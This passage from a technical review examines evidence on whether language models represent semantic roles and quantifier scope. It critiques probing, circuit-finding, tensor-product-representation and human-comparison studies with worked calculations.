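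Other encodings, including states joined end to end, do not remove this limit. A linear classifier's score for a pair is the sum of a number for the first sentence, a number for the second and a constant. If an active and a passive sentence are each written with either person as the giver, the four sentences form two active-passive pairs with the same roles and two with reversed roles. Both sets of pairs contain the same four sentences, so their total scores are equal. The classifier therefore cannot put both reversed pairs above its threshold and both same-role pairs below it, and it gets at most three of the four right. This assumes that the active sentence always comes first, but the limit also holds on average if the order is random.

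The order of the sentences in each pair determines whether the limit applied in the experiment. The paper does not give this order, but it reports 9,000 training pairs per fold. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, or 180 without the ten that repeat a construction, and 50 × 180 = 9,000. So each pair appeared only once, in one order.

One GPT-2 fold reached 99.5 per cent, and the best attention head averaged 79 per cent. Both are above 75 per cent, so the order of subtraction must have depended on who the giver was. This would happen if, for example, the researchers listed all twelve sentences with the man as giver before the twelve with the woman as giver, and always subtracted the later sentence from the earlier one. Every reversed pair would then give +2, and a single threshold would be enough.

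The 75 per cent limit therefore does not explain the low scores, but an order like this causes two other problems:

- **It gives away part of the answer.** If the active construction comes before the passive in the list, a pair with the passive first is always a reversed pair. A classifier could reach 75 per cent by detecting this, with no information about roles.
- **It requires memorization.** In a set about a chef and a painter, nothing about either word determines whose sentences come first in the list. The classifier has to learn this separately for each pair of nouns.

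Attention heads may have avoided the second problem. The classifier could tell the two versions apart only if the ten weights were arranged by person, with the verb's attention to the man, for example, always listed before its attention to the woman. A single rule, such as "the verb gives more attention to the first person", would then work for all fifty sets. The hidden states were not labeled by person in this way, so the arrangement of the data may explain part of the gap between them and the best head.

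A low score on this task is only weak evidence that the hidden states do not encode roles in a general form, though none of this shows that they do. A better, more direct question would be whether a given person is the giver in a given sentence, and more recent studies have come closer to asking it.

### Why newer probes disagree

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, probed three much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in several constructions. One noun in each pair was the target, which was the agent as often as the patient and came first as often as second. The probe had to predict whether the target was the agent.

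In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its word embeddings. They then froze the layers and trained a linear probe to answer questions about sentences. For example, given the question "Who took a walk?" and the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park", the probe should mark "The dog".

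The table compares these results with those for GPT-2's best layer.

| Study | State the probe reads | Question | What is new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denning and colleagues | full stop | Same roles or reversed? | constructions | about 63% |
| Dawlah and colleagues | last token | Is the target the agent? | sentences only | 97.5–98.9% |
| Dawlah and colleagues | last token | Is the target the agent? | nouns | 28% |
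| Dawlah and colleagues | target noun | Is the target the agent? | nouns | 59–64% |
| Griffiths and Musolesi | every word | Which words are the answer? | sentences only | 36–45 F1 |

The first two rows differ in the question asked as well as the models tested, so they don't establish that newer models encode roles far better than GPT-2. A linear probe can answer "Is the doctor the agent?" from a single direction. The probe also had to handle new constructions in the first row, but not in the second. The choice of token is unlikely to explain the gap between the rows, since both studies read the end of the sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also read subjects and objects accurately from the full stop in models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, though only in active sentences of one form.

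Accuracy drops from 98 to 28 per cent in the same models, at the same token, when the only change is that the test uses a pair of nouns the probe has not seen. At the end of the sentence, the probe has no indication of which noun is the target. It has learned to separate "the doctor is the agent" from "the nurse is the agent", and likewise for the teacher and the student, but this does not identify the driver rather than the passenger as the target in a new pair. This explains why the probe fails, but not why it scores well below 50 per cent. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the probing setup, because it appeared in every part of the state they tested.

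The 98 per cent therefore shows that roles can be decoded for familiar nouns. Neither figure, the 98 or the 28 per cent, shows whether the models encode "agent" in a form that applies to any noun. A claim about such a general encoding would need a probe tested on new nouns and new constructions together, and none of these studies includes that test.

Reading the state at the target noun makes it clear which noun the probe is being tested on. But these models process text from left to right, so a noun's state cannot reflect the words after it. In "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse", the state at "doctor" is the same, and a probe can do no better than chance, or 50 per cent. At "nurse", the verb has already appeared, so accuracy can at best reach 100 per cent. If the target is equally often the first and the second noun, the highest possible accuracy on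 actives and passives is 75 per cent.

Compared with that limit, 59 to 64 per cent is a moderate result. The probe may also have fitted its training nouns too closely, because it had only two pairs to learn from. When it used a small random slice of the same states, its accuracy on new nouns ranged from 57.5 to 71.3 per cent, so using the full state was not always better.

Dawlah and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether roles appear in the part of a state that people can most easily read as words. Earlier research had linked each word in a model's vocabulary to a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word. Dawlah and colleagues rebuilt each state from at most 16 of these directions and probed the result. With familiar nouns, accuracy at the last token was only 57 to 59 per cent, slightly below the 59 to 64 per cent for a random slice of the same size. When they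 removed this part and probed the rest of the state, accuracy was 95 to 98 per cent. A tool that lists the words linked to a state could therefore show "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" without showing who treated whom, even when a probe can read this from the same state.

The low scores in the last row come from a different measure. Tenney and colleagues gave their probe the participant and had it predict the role. Griffiths and Musolesi gave theirs the role, phrased as a question, and had it find the participant. The second probe's F1 score measures how many words its marked answer shares with the correct one, so a score of 45 cannot be compared with 94.6 for labels or with a percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

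The researchers' own comparisons are more useful. Models with random layers scored 24 to 26, and models trained fully on the task scored 45 to 66. The frozen models closed 47 to 60 per cent of that gap. Griffiths and Musolesi call decodable information emergent only if it comes from what the layers learned during pre-training, so a model must at least score higher than one with random layers.

The gap of 12 to 19 points meets that condition. But the researchers let the word embeddings change while they trained the probe, because the models had never seen the marker that separates the question from the sentence. Some of the improvement could come from new embeddings that work well with the frozen layers. When only the marker's embedding could change, the layers still made a statistically significant contribution in the two largest models.

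## Do models use role information when they predict words?

A probe may recover the agent from a model's states even if the model doesn't use that information. Next-word prediction can test whether it does, because the most likely word often depends on the role it will fill. The next word is likely to be a destination, such as "office", after "The courier delivered the package to the", but a means of delivery, such as "truck", after "The courier delivered the package with the". If a model relies on roles to make these predictions, disabling the components that carry role information should make the predictions worse.

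### One circuit per role?

Those two prompts come from *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, in which Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) looked for the circuits behind eight roles: goal, source, path, location, instrument, beneficiary, time and topic. They left out agent and patient, so the study concerns the participants and circumstances that English usually marks with a preposition. They studied three Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion.

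A program builds both prompts of a pair from the same subject, verb and object, so only the preposition differs. It draws the answers from lists of places for locations, tools for instruments and people for beneficiaries. Some prompts are odd, such as "The driver sent the wall to the". The researchers kept a pair only if the model's most probable next word was the listed answer in both prompts, which left about 6,000 to 8,000 pairs per model.

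They then scored every connection between components with a refined form of attribution patching. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

S(u → v) = Δ(u) · ḡ(v)

where Δ(u) is the difference between u's activations in the two prompts, and ḡ(v) is the gradient at v, averaged over five inputs spaced between the prompts. Ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient at one point only. In the earlier example, where M(a) = a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3, this gave an estimate of 4 instead of 8. The average gradient at 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3 is 4.4, which gives a much better estimate of 4.4 × 2 = 8.8.

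The circuit for a role consists of the 200 highest-scoring connections. When Aljaafari and colleagues left only these connections active in the largest Pythia model, it kept about 64 per cent of its performance on instruments and 78 per cent on locations. The circuits therefore account for much of the model's performance, but a good part of it depends on the rest of the network.

**How compact are the circuits?** The paper's main evidence of compactness is that 20 components hold 89 to 92 per cent of the attribution (the total score of the connections). But this is a share of the circuit's total, not the whole model's. The finished circuits have only 31 to 36 components, so 20 of them would hold 56 to 65 per cent even if all were equally important. The largest Pythia model in the paper has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers. If the input and output are also counted, as they are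 in the paper, a circuit includes between a fifth and a quarter of that model's components. The smallest Pythia model has 32 components, so its top 20 are most of the network.

To measure how far different models share components, the researchers took the 30 most important components in each model. For each pair of models, they divided the number of components in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap ranged from 24 to 51 per cent and was highest between the largest Pythia model and Llama, which shared about 20 of their 30 components.

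Most of these could be feed-forward layers, since both models have 16 layers. In simplified diagrams of the eight Pythia circuits, 14 to 16 of the 18 to 22 components are not attention heads. If both top-30 lists contained all 16 feed-forward layers plus the input and output, those 18 components would give an overlap of 18/42, or 43 per cent, for almost any task. Attention heads would add few matches, because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary in separately trained models. The connections overlapped by only 11 to 17 per cent.

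Aljaafari and colleagues also estimated when each circuit becomes indispensable during the model's 143,000 training steps. Their estimates are step 32 for instruments, step 128 for locations and step 512 for times. The beneficiary circuit never met their threshold for being indispensable.

These dates are hard to interpret as the points when roles emerge, because the paper lists the goal circuit as indispensable at step 0, when the weights are still random. It is also unclear what the test measures. The text describes removing the circuit and observing a drop in performance, but by the paper's definitions, the algorithm in the appendix compares the full model with the circuit alone. A gap between those two would show that the model needs components outside the circuit.

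### What follows a preposition

The larger problem is that the preposition reveals the role. A model could learn that "to the" often precedes places and "with the" often precedes tools, without representing either as a participant in a delivery. The filtering makes this worse because it keeps a pair only if the listed answer is the model's top prediction, which might be the noun it most often predicts after that preposition.

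The researchers replaced the prepositions with others that mark the same role. For locations they used "in the", "at the" and "near the", and for instruments "with the", "using the" and "by the". They tested only these two roles, in one model, and kept only the prompts where the model's answer stayed the same. The original circuit's share of the full model's performance rose from about 64 to 66 per cent for instruments and fell from 78 to 73 per cent for locations.

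This is good evidence that the circuits are not tied to a single preposition. But a circuit that groups prepositions by the nouns that tend to follow them would pass the same test, because "in", "at" and "near" all come before words for places. The paper also proposes checking whether the new prompts yield circuits with the same components, but reports no result.

A stronger control would keep the preposition and change the role. Aljaafari and colleagues point out that "with" introduces an instrument in "with the truck" but a companion in "with Mary". A model would have to combine the preposition with the verb to identify the role in prompts such as "The courier cut the rope with the" and "The courier danced with the". If the instrument circuit mattered for the first prompt but not the second, the preposition alone could not explain the difference.

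Some evidence also suggests that several roles share a mechanism. The paper reports that circuits for different roles have few important components in common, which fits its claim that each role has its own. But it also finds two late attention heads that each belong to at least seven of the eight circuits. One would expect such heads if the model did some of the same processing for any prepositional phrase, such as retrieving a suitable noun.

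### Roles or kinds of noun?

The circuits might instead select a kind of noun without using roles, because the beneficiaries in the word lists are always people, the instruments are tools and the locations are places. The most familiar distinction between kinds of noun is animacy. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched for a circuit that distinguishes animate from inanimate nouns, using prompts that keep the preposition and change the verb. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a thing, such as "storm".

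The researchers compared the average score a model gives to more than 400 nouns for people with the average it gives to a similar number of inanimate nouns. GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters favored the right kind of noun in both prompts of a pair 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers then kept the successful pairs and looked for the smallest circuit that could restore 85 per cent of the difference between the two prompts.

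Qwen 3 needed 1.7 per cent of its connections, and the other models needed 7 to 13 per cent. Removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model cut the difference between the prompts to less than a tenth of its original size. Removing 20 random connections had no comparable effect.

Some of the relevant information is available before the model has combined any words. The vectors for verbs like "inspected" are already separate from those for verbs like "flooded" at the input to the first layer. A model could therefore learn which nouns go with which verbs, much as it could learn which nouns follow which prepositions, without representing who did what.

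The circuits also depended on the task. When Punzo and colleagues took new prompts from BLiMP and kept their lists of nouns, the circuits in three models were 70 to 95 per cent accurate, but Qwen's scored 33 per cent. When they also replaced the nouns with names, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5 and 52 per cent, although the full models still scored 84 to 94 per cent. The circuits evidently capture only part of the information about animacy that the models use.

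Animacy is a serious rival explanation for the beneficiary circuit, since the circuit's answers are all people. It explains less about instruments and locations, because tools and places are both inanimate, but finer categories of nouns could still account for the results.

The prompts about the bridge do not separate animacy from role either. An engineer who inspects a bridge acts deliberately, which is one of Dowty's properties of agents, and a storm that floods it does not. To separate animacy from role, a prompt needs two people as candidate answers, as in "The chef pushed the painter. The one who did the pushing was the", where neither animacy nor the kind of noun can help.

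### Binding a word to its role

To complete the sentence about the chef and the painter, a model has to match each person with the right role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. If a hidden state were just the sum of the vectors for "chef", "pushed" and "painter", it would be the same for "The chef pushed the painter" and "The painter pushed the chef", because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

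The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It uses one vector for each word, called a filler, and one for each role. To bind a word to a role, we multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the word-role pairs represents the sentence.

Take just the two nouns, with invented vectors:

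- chef = (2, 1) and painter = (1, 3)
- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1)

| | Chef as subject | Painter as object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |

If the nouns swap roles, the sum becomes (3, −1) and (4, 2). The left column, which adds the two words, stays the same. The right column changes sign, so its sign shows which noun is the subject.

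To recover the subject, we need an unbinding vector that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject vector and 0 when multiplied with the object vector. Here it is (½, ½). Multiplying each row of the sum by it gives

3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2

4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1

which is (2, 1), the vector for "chef". The unbinding vector for the object is (½, −½), and it gives (1, 3), the vector for "painter". Exact unbinding is possible whenever no role vector is a combination of the others.

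A hidden state is a list rather than a grid, so Zhang and McCoy add a linear transformation:

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the vectors for the subject, verb and object of a sentence, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the vectors for their roles. The symbol ⊗ is the multiplication in the table. Training adjusts all these vectors, along with W and b, to bring the result as close as possible to the model's actual states.

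They fitted this equation to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. On sentences not used in the fitting, it explained 71 per cent of the variation (R²) in the state at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, 64 per cent in OLMo-2-13B and 74 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

One can also build a probe from the fitted equation by approximately reversing W, unbinding the subject, and finding the occupation whose vector best fits the result. These steps are all linear, so they combine into an ordinary linear probe that needs no further training. In the language models, its accuracy was close to that of a trained probe. The gap was larger in ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors for search, where the constructed probe identified the subject 90 per cent of the time and the trained probe 99 per cent.

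### Does a good fit show binding?

The fit alone is weaker evidence of binding than it seems. In the language models, each word's fitted vector has 256 numbers and there are only 82 words, so W can turn "chef as subject" and "chef as object" into two unrelated vectors, as if they were different words. A good fit therefore shows that the state is roughly a sum of one contribution from each position, but not that the model has a general way to combine any noun with any role.

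A better test leaves some word-role pairs out of the data used to fit the equation. For example, "scientist" might appear in that data as an object but never as a subject. The equation can then predict the state for a sentence with "scientist" as its subject only if the model represents that word in the same systematic way as others. When Zhang and McCoy ran this test on three models that produce sentence vectors, R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on average.

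McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this test on seven language models, using sentences with two clauses that each have a subject and an object. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's state at the full stop. Then they gave this network the states predicted by the equation and counted how often it produced the right sentence.

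The baseline for these results is generous because it assumes that the network identifies all the words and places the familiar ones correctly. If three words are in roles where they never appeared during fitting, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them, so guessing is right one time in six. All seven models did substantially better than the baseline. This is evidence that the states combine words and positions systematically, although the separate network, not the language model, decoded them.

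Animacy cannot explain this result or the ones from Zhang and McCoy, because the nouns that trade places all refer to people.

### Patching with an equation

To find out whether a language model uses these bindings, Zhang and McCoy used activation patching. One prompt begins "the linguist will see the student" and continues "the student will be seen by the", so the correct next word is "linguist". In the other prompt, "actor" replaces "linguist".

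Besides patching in the usual way, they computed the new state from the equation by taking an existing state, subtracting the fitted contribution of one noun as subject, and adding that of the other. Across all layers and 14 token positions, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998 in OLMo and at least 0.9999 in Qwen and GPT-OSS.

This high correlation is less informative than it sounds, because most patches probably do almost nothing. For example, the first word is the same in both prompts, so patching its state cannot change the answer. The position where patching has the most effect shifts from the subject in early layers to the last word in late ones, so many combinations of layer and position have little effect.

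Suppose 90 out of 100 patches have no effect with either method. Five of the other ten have an effect of 0.8 with ordinary patching and 1 with the equation, and these values are reversed for the other five. The methods rank these ten in opposite orders, yet the correlation over all 100 is 0.97. Zhang and McCoy do not report a separate correlation for the patches that have an effect.

Their average errors are more reassuring. The two methods differed by 0.0005 to 0.0014 on average, where an effect of 1 means that the patch fully restores the other answer. Even if only a tenth of the patches had any effect and all of the error fell on them, their average difference would be at most about 0.014. The equation can be this accurate despite its modest fit because it changes only the subject's contribution and leaves the rest of the state in place, including everything it fails to capture.

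But a model can answer the prompt correctly without knowing who saw whom. The second sentence already mentions the student, so the model only has to name the other person. Researchers have traced a similar process in GPT-2 for sentences about Mary and John. The patch changes who the other person is, and the equation describes that change accurately, but the model may be using only a list of the people mentioned.

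A more demanding test would use two prompts with the same two people in opposite roles. One could begin "The linguist will help the student" and the other "The student will help the linguist", and both could continue "The one who will help is the". Both prompts would mention the same people, so only their roles would determine the answer.

### Subject, agent or position?

Even then, the template would leave it unclear what the role vector represents. Its sentences are all active, so the vector that Zhang and McCoy call "subject" could equally stand for the agent or the first noun. Their verbs also include "see", whose subject is usually an experiencer rather than an agent, but the equation uses the same role vector for agents and experiencers.

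McCoy and colleagues separated position from syntax by varying the construction. Their sentences included passives, subordinate clauses and pairs of clauses, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". They fitted the equation once with roles based on each word's distance from the beginning and end of the sentence, and once with roles based on its place in the syntax tree. The distance-based roles worked much better in all seven models, so the state at the full stop seems to record mainly word order.

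The scoring may have favored this result. The network that read the states had to reproduce the sentence word for word, and a syntactic description does not always determine word order. For example, the clause "after the sailor hired the photographer" can come at the beginning or end of a sentence without changing its place in the syntax tree.

Their most direct evidence about whether models use role information comes from GPT-OSS. They asked it to turn active sentences into passives, change their tense, or turn them into questions. In every layer, they replaced its states for the input sentence with states computed from the equation. In this test, syntactic roles worked better than positions, and GPT-OSS performed almost as well with the states computed from syntactic roles as with its own.

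The researchers then edited single bindings. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits succeeded 98 per cent of the time for adjectives, 96 per cent for relative clauses and 89 per cent for prepositional phrases. Some relative clauses required a verb to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS made that change too.

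The model binds items in computer code in a similar way. When a program defined two lists, x and y, the researchers edited the model's states to move a letter from one list to the other, and GPT-OSS gave the output for the altered lists 95 per cent of the time.

Editing only the states of the word that moved was much less effective than these edits, although editing a single word's states was usually enough to replace it with another word. Structural information therefore seems to be spread over the states of several words. Edits that followed word order but ignored syntax also had low accuracy, so the successful edits were not just changing positions.

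This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles when it rewrites sentences. The evidence that it uses semantic roles is weaker, because every input sentence was active, so its subject was normally also the doer. A test with passive inputs could compare two versions of the equation, one that labels each noun by its grammatical role and one that labels it by its semantic role. If bindings learned from active sentences predicted the effects of edits better with the semantic labels, the model would be using something closer to semantic roles.

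## Do models interpret ambiguous scope as people do?

In the tests on semantic roles, researchers edited a model's states to see whether a specific behavior changed, such as which person the model named next. Interventions on scope also need a behavior that depends on the reading. If a model's output is the same on either reading, no edit can show that the reading matters. A probe also has no label to predict for an ambiguous sentence unless researchers know which reading the model favors. Most work on scope has therefore started by comparing models' interpretations with people's.

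### Choosing between two readings

Kamath and colleagues carried out the first large study, with nearly 1,000 ambiguous sentences. Most contain two quantifiers, as in "Every laptop is facing a glitch". Others combine a quantifier with negation ("I didn't pass all of my exams") or with an adverb ("I generally spar with two boxers"). They tested models from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2023 (Llama 2 and GPT-4).

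In the direct test, a model reads a sentence and chooses the likelier of two statements about it. After "There are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table", for example, it chooses between all the chairs being around the same table and their not being so. The majority's answer counts as correct, and guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the first 153 sentences, including the control in which models saw only the two statements:

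| | With the sentence | Without it | With it, surface preferred | With it, inverse preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | | 89% | 91% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 58% | 67% | 57% | 61% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 88% | 70% | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91% | 75% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% | 98% | 99% |

The smallest Llama did better without the sentence, so its score doesn't measure how it interprets scope. GPT-4 did use the sentence. Where people preferred the inverse reading, its accuracy rose from 65 per cent without the sentence to 99 per cent with it. It also agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. On a second set of 837 sentences, most of which it had generated, GPT-4 scored 96 per cent.

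But removing the sentence also removes words such as "evenly spaced" and "circular", which suggest a single table whatever the scope of "six" and "a". A stricter control would keep the words and scramble their order, as Mahowald and colleagues did when they tested how well people could identify who performed an action.

### Plausibility or structure?

People use plausibility too, and *Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026) measures how much. Its 390 sentences come from American radio and television and have the form "every … not", such as "Everything has not moved to California". The surface reading of that sentence is that nothing has moved to California, and the inverse reading is that not everything has. Participants saw each sentence in context and moved a slider between paraphrases of the two readings. About 53 per cent of their ratings strongly favored the inverse reading and 29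 per cent the surface reading.

The paper explains such preferences with a model of a listener who assumes that the speaker is telling the truth. Suppose someone says "Every marble isn't red" about three marbles, each of which is red with probability p. The chance that each reading is true is

surface (none is red): (1 − p)³

inverse (not all are red): 1 − p³

If p is 0.1, these are 0.729 and 0.999, so both readings are likely to be true, which gives little reason to prefer either. If p is 0.9, they are 0.001 and 0.271, so the inverse reading is far more likely to be true. The full model also accounts for how informative each reading is. With the paper's settings, it gives the inverse reading a probability of about 43 per cent when p is 0.1 and 99 per cent when p is 0.9.

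In a test of this on the real sentences, other participants read only the preceding context and rated how likely the positive claim was. For "everybody is not sitting home waiting for some pollster to call", they rated how likely a random person was to be sitting home waiting for a pollster to call. Higher ratings went with more inverse readings, but the effect was small. An increase of one unit in the log-odds of the rating raised the predicted preference for the inverse reading from 64 to 65 per cent. Measured this way, plausibility leaves most of the variation in people's interpretations unexplained.

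A language model might rely on plausibility much more heavily than people do. It could get Kamath and colleagues' sentences about the Big Mac and the networking event right just by knowing about burgers and events. A test that isolates structure has to keep the situation the same and change the grammar. In Ruys and Winter's two sentences about midwestern cities, the sensible reading is the same, but the grammar allows it in only one of them. If a model assigns that reading to both sentences, plausibility is overriding grammar.

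*Plausibility guides interpretation* describes a 1973 experiment that suggests another pair of sentences. All participants preferred the inverse reading of "All the boys didn't arrive, did they?" but gave "All the boys didn't leave until midnight" only the surface reading. Expectations about boys can hardly explain the difference. On the inverse reading, the second sentence would have to deny that all the boys "left until midnight", which makes no sense. A model could still learn to associate "until" with one reading, so a good test would need several such contrasts. Accuracy averaged over unrelated sentences can't show whether a model responds to any of these contrasts.

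### The same stories in English and Chinese

Translation also changes the grammar while keeping the situation the same. Most linguists hold that the Chinese counterpart of "Every child climbed a tree" has only the surface reading, although some experiments suggest that Chinese speakers can get the inverse reading.

Fang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences in each language, half with "every" before "a" and half with "a" before "every". They paired each sentence with two stories, one meant to favor each reading, and measured the sentence's surprisal after each story. Surprisal is −log(probability), so a lower value means that the model assigned the sentence a higher probability. The researchers took lower surprisal after one story as a preference for that story's reading. They tested seven models, none with more than 7 billion parameters. The table shows four of them, with surprisal after the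 surface story to the left of the slash and surprisal after the inverse story to the right.

| Model | "Every … a", English | "Every … a", Chinese | "A … every", English | "A … every", Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.6 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.3 / 3.3 |
| BERT-large | 1.4 / 1.7 | 4.0 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 4.9 / 4.0 |
| GPT-2 (English) | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 4.6 / 4.3 | 2.2 / 2.0 |
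| Llama (English) | 3.1 / 3.4 | 1.4 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 1.8 |

Fang and colleagues' conclusion that most models prefer surface scope, as people do, holds only for "every … a" sentences. In "a … every" sentences, every model that showed a significant preference favored the inverse story, while people favor surface scope even more strongly than in "every … a" sentences. In *Scope Interpretation*, He and Fang also found from reading times that people process the surface reading of "a … every" sentences faster than the inverse one.

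The models' odd preference may come from the wording of the stories. In the sample item for "A child climbed every tree", the surface story is about "a boy" and never uses "child", while the inverse story mentions "three children" and "each child". Language models tend to assign higher probability to repeated words, so "child" would be more predictable after the inverse story regardless of how the model interprets the scope.

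The comparison between languages has a problem too. Fang and colleagues report that only the two BERT models matched the human pattern, in which inverse readings are less likely in Chinese than in English in both orders. But these models' surprisal was higher for the Chinese sentences after either kind of story. For "every … a", BERT-base's surprisal was 1.8 in English and 3.7 in Chinese after inverse stories, and 1.6 in English and 3.7 in Chinese after surface stories.

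Comparing the two stories within each language is fairer. BERT-large's surprisal for "every … a" was 0.3 higher after the inverse story than after the surface story in English, but 0.6 lower in Chinese, which is the reverse of the human pattern. By this measure, none of the seven models disfavored the inverse reading of "every … a" more in Chinese than in English.

The study also gives each model a human-similarity score, which rises as the model's distribution of responses gets closer to people's ratings of similar items. Scores exceeded 0.7 for most groups of speakers, with the GPT-2 family doing best and BERT worst. English GPT-2 preferred the opposite reading from people in "a … every" sentences, so a high score evidently doesn't require agreement about scope. A later version, *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2026), adds that models behaved differently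 when given the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker, so a preference measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

### What a later pronoun can refer to

Scope also limits what later sentences can refer to. In "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest", "he" refers to the farmer. If "every farmer" replaces "a farmer", the second sentence sounds odd, because the scope of "every" ends with the first sentence. The story is equally plausible either way, so world knowledge is less useful for this test.

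Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, built 9,816 sentences around such contrasts. A model might simply dislike "every farmer", so they also used one-sentence versions, such as "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest", where the pronoun is fine. Splitting the sentence in two should cost more probability with "every" than with "a":

P(one sentence, a) − P(two sentences, a) < P(one sentence, every) − P(two sentences, every)

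They used probabilities to test four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two older-style OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. They asked GPT-4o and human participants which of two sentences was more acceptable. The table shows how often each group preferred the version that semantic theory predicts. For the six models tested with probabilities, the first two rows use comparisons like the one above, and the other rows compare the probability of the second sentence alone.

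| Context that should allow the pronoun | Context that should not | Six models (average) | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer worked in the field. | Every farmer worked in the field. | 77% | 86% | 94% |
| The farmer owns a cow, and he beats it. | If the farmer owns a cow, he beats it. | 98% | 57% | 80% |
| The farmer owned a cow. | The farmer didn't own a cow. | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| The same, with "In fact" before the next sentence | The same, with "In fact" | 27% | 77% | 73% |
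| It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow. | The farmer didn't own a cow. | 60% | 78% | 59% |

In the "in fact" row, adding those words reversed the six models' preference, even though they don't change whether there is a cow for "it" to refer to. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models associate "in fact" with a preceding negation. If so, the models' 70 per cent on the plain version may also depend partly on particular words. GPT-4o and the human participants kept their preference. GPT-4o is stronger than the six models, but it also answered a different kind of question, so the study doesn't show which of these differences explains its result.

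The six models followed the theory about "if" more closely than people did. When the next sentence began with "he" instead of "it", as in "He also feeds it", people preferred the "if" version, contrary to the theory, while the models still preferred the other version.

### Newer models

Much more capable models have appeared since GPT-4o, but there is little evidence about how they handle scope. Fang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, on their stories by asking it how likely each sentence was to come next. It favored the surface story in 97 per cent of Chinese cases and 73 per cent of English ones, which is consistent with the difference between Chinese and English speakers.

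Wording could again explain the result. In the sample item for "Every child climbed a tree", the Chinese surface-scope story contains the test sentence word for word, but the Chinese inverse-scope story does not. Both English stories contain it. The researchers describe the test as exploratory.

Tests from 2026 mostly include scope as one part of a broader task. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on questions that require combining text, an image and a sound. The questions cover 18 categories of ambiguity, including one for the scope of quantifiers, negation and words like "must". The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90 per cent of individual questions correctly, compared with 95 per cent for people. It got every question in a related group right only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. These scores combine all 18 categories, so they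 don't show how well a system handles scope.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) shows why the distinction matters when a model turns English into formal instructions. One of its examples can mean either that each rover can avoid some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each, or that there is a single area all of them can avoid. If the model chose the wrong reading, a system built to those instructions would guarantee something other than what the writer meant.

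GPT-4 had already scored 98 per cent on Kamath and colleagues' direct test in 2023, so rerunning it on current models would add little. Strong models can pick the reading that most people prefer in clear cases, but this result does not show whether they can also get the other reading.

### Are both readings available?

A sentence can allow a reading that is nobody's first choice. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which checks translations from English into logic, describes 42 sentences of the form "As are not B". People normally take "Cats are not dogs" to mean that no cat is a dog, but a standard computational grammar also allows the weaker reading that not all cats are dogs. The proposed translations of all 42 sentences had this weaker meaning, so a test that accepts only the preferred reading would mark them wrong.

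Kamath and colleagues used the follow-up sentences about Bachi and his two professors to look for signs of both readings. Their score α was positive on average for all 13 models tested, and significantly positive for all but the smallest GPT-2. The strongest model, text-davinci-003, had a positive score on all 29 sentences in the first set and on 90 per cent of the 110 in the second. Its scores correlated with scores based on people's ratings at 0.62 and 0.48. They left out GPT-4 because they couldn't get its probabilities.

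However, a model with only the surface reading would also get a positive α. In the earlier example, "He likes those two professors" was 20 times as probable as the other follow-up after the control sentence, and α was about 2.3. Suppose a model gives the ambiguous sentence only its surface reading, so that the same follow-up is only one-twentieth as probable as the other there. Then

α = log 20 − log(1/20) ≈ 6.0

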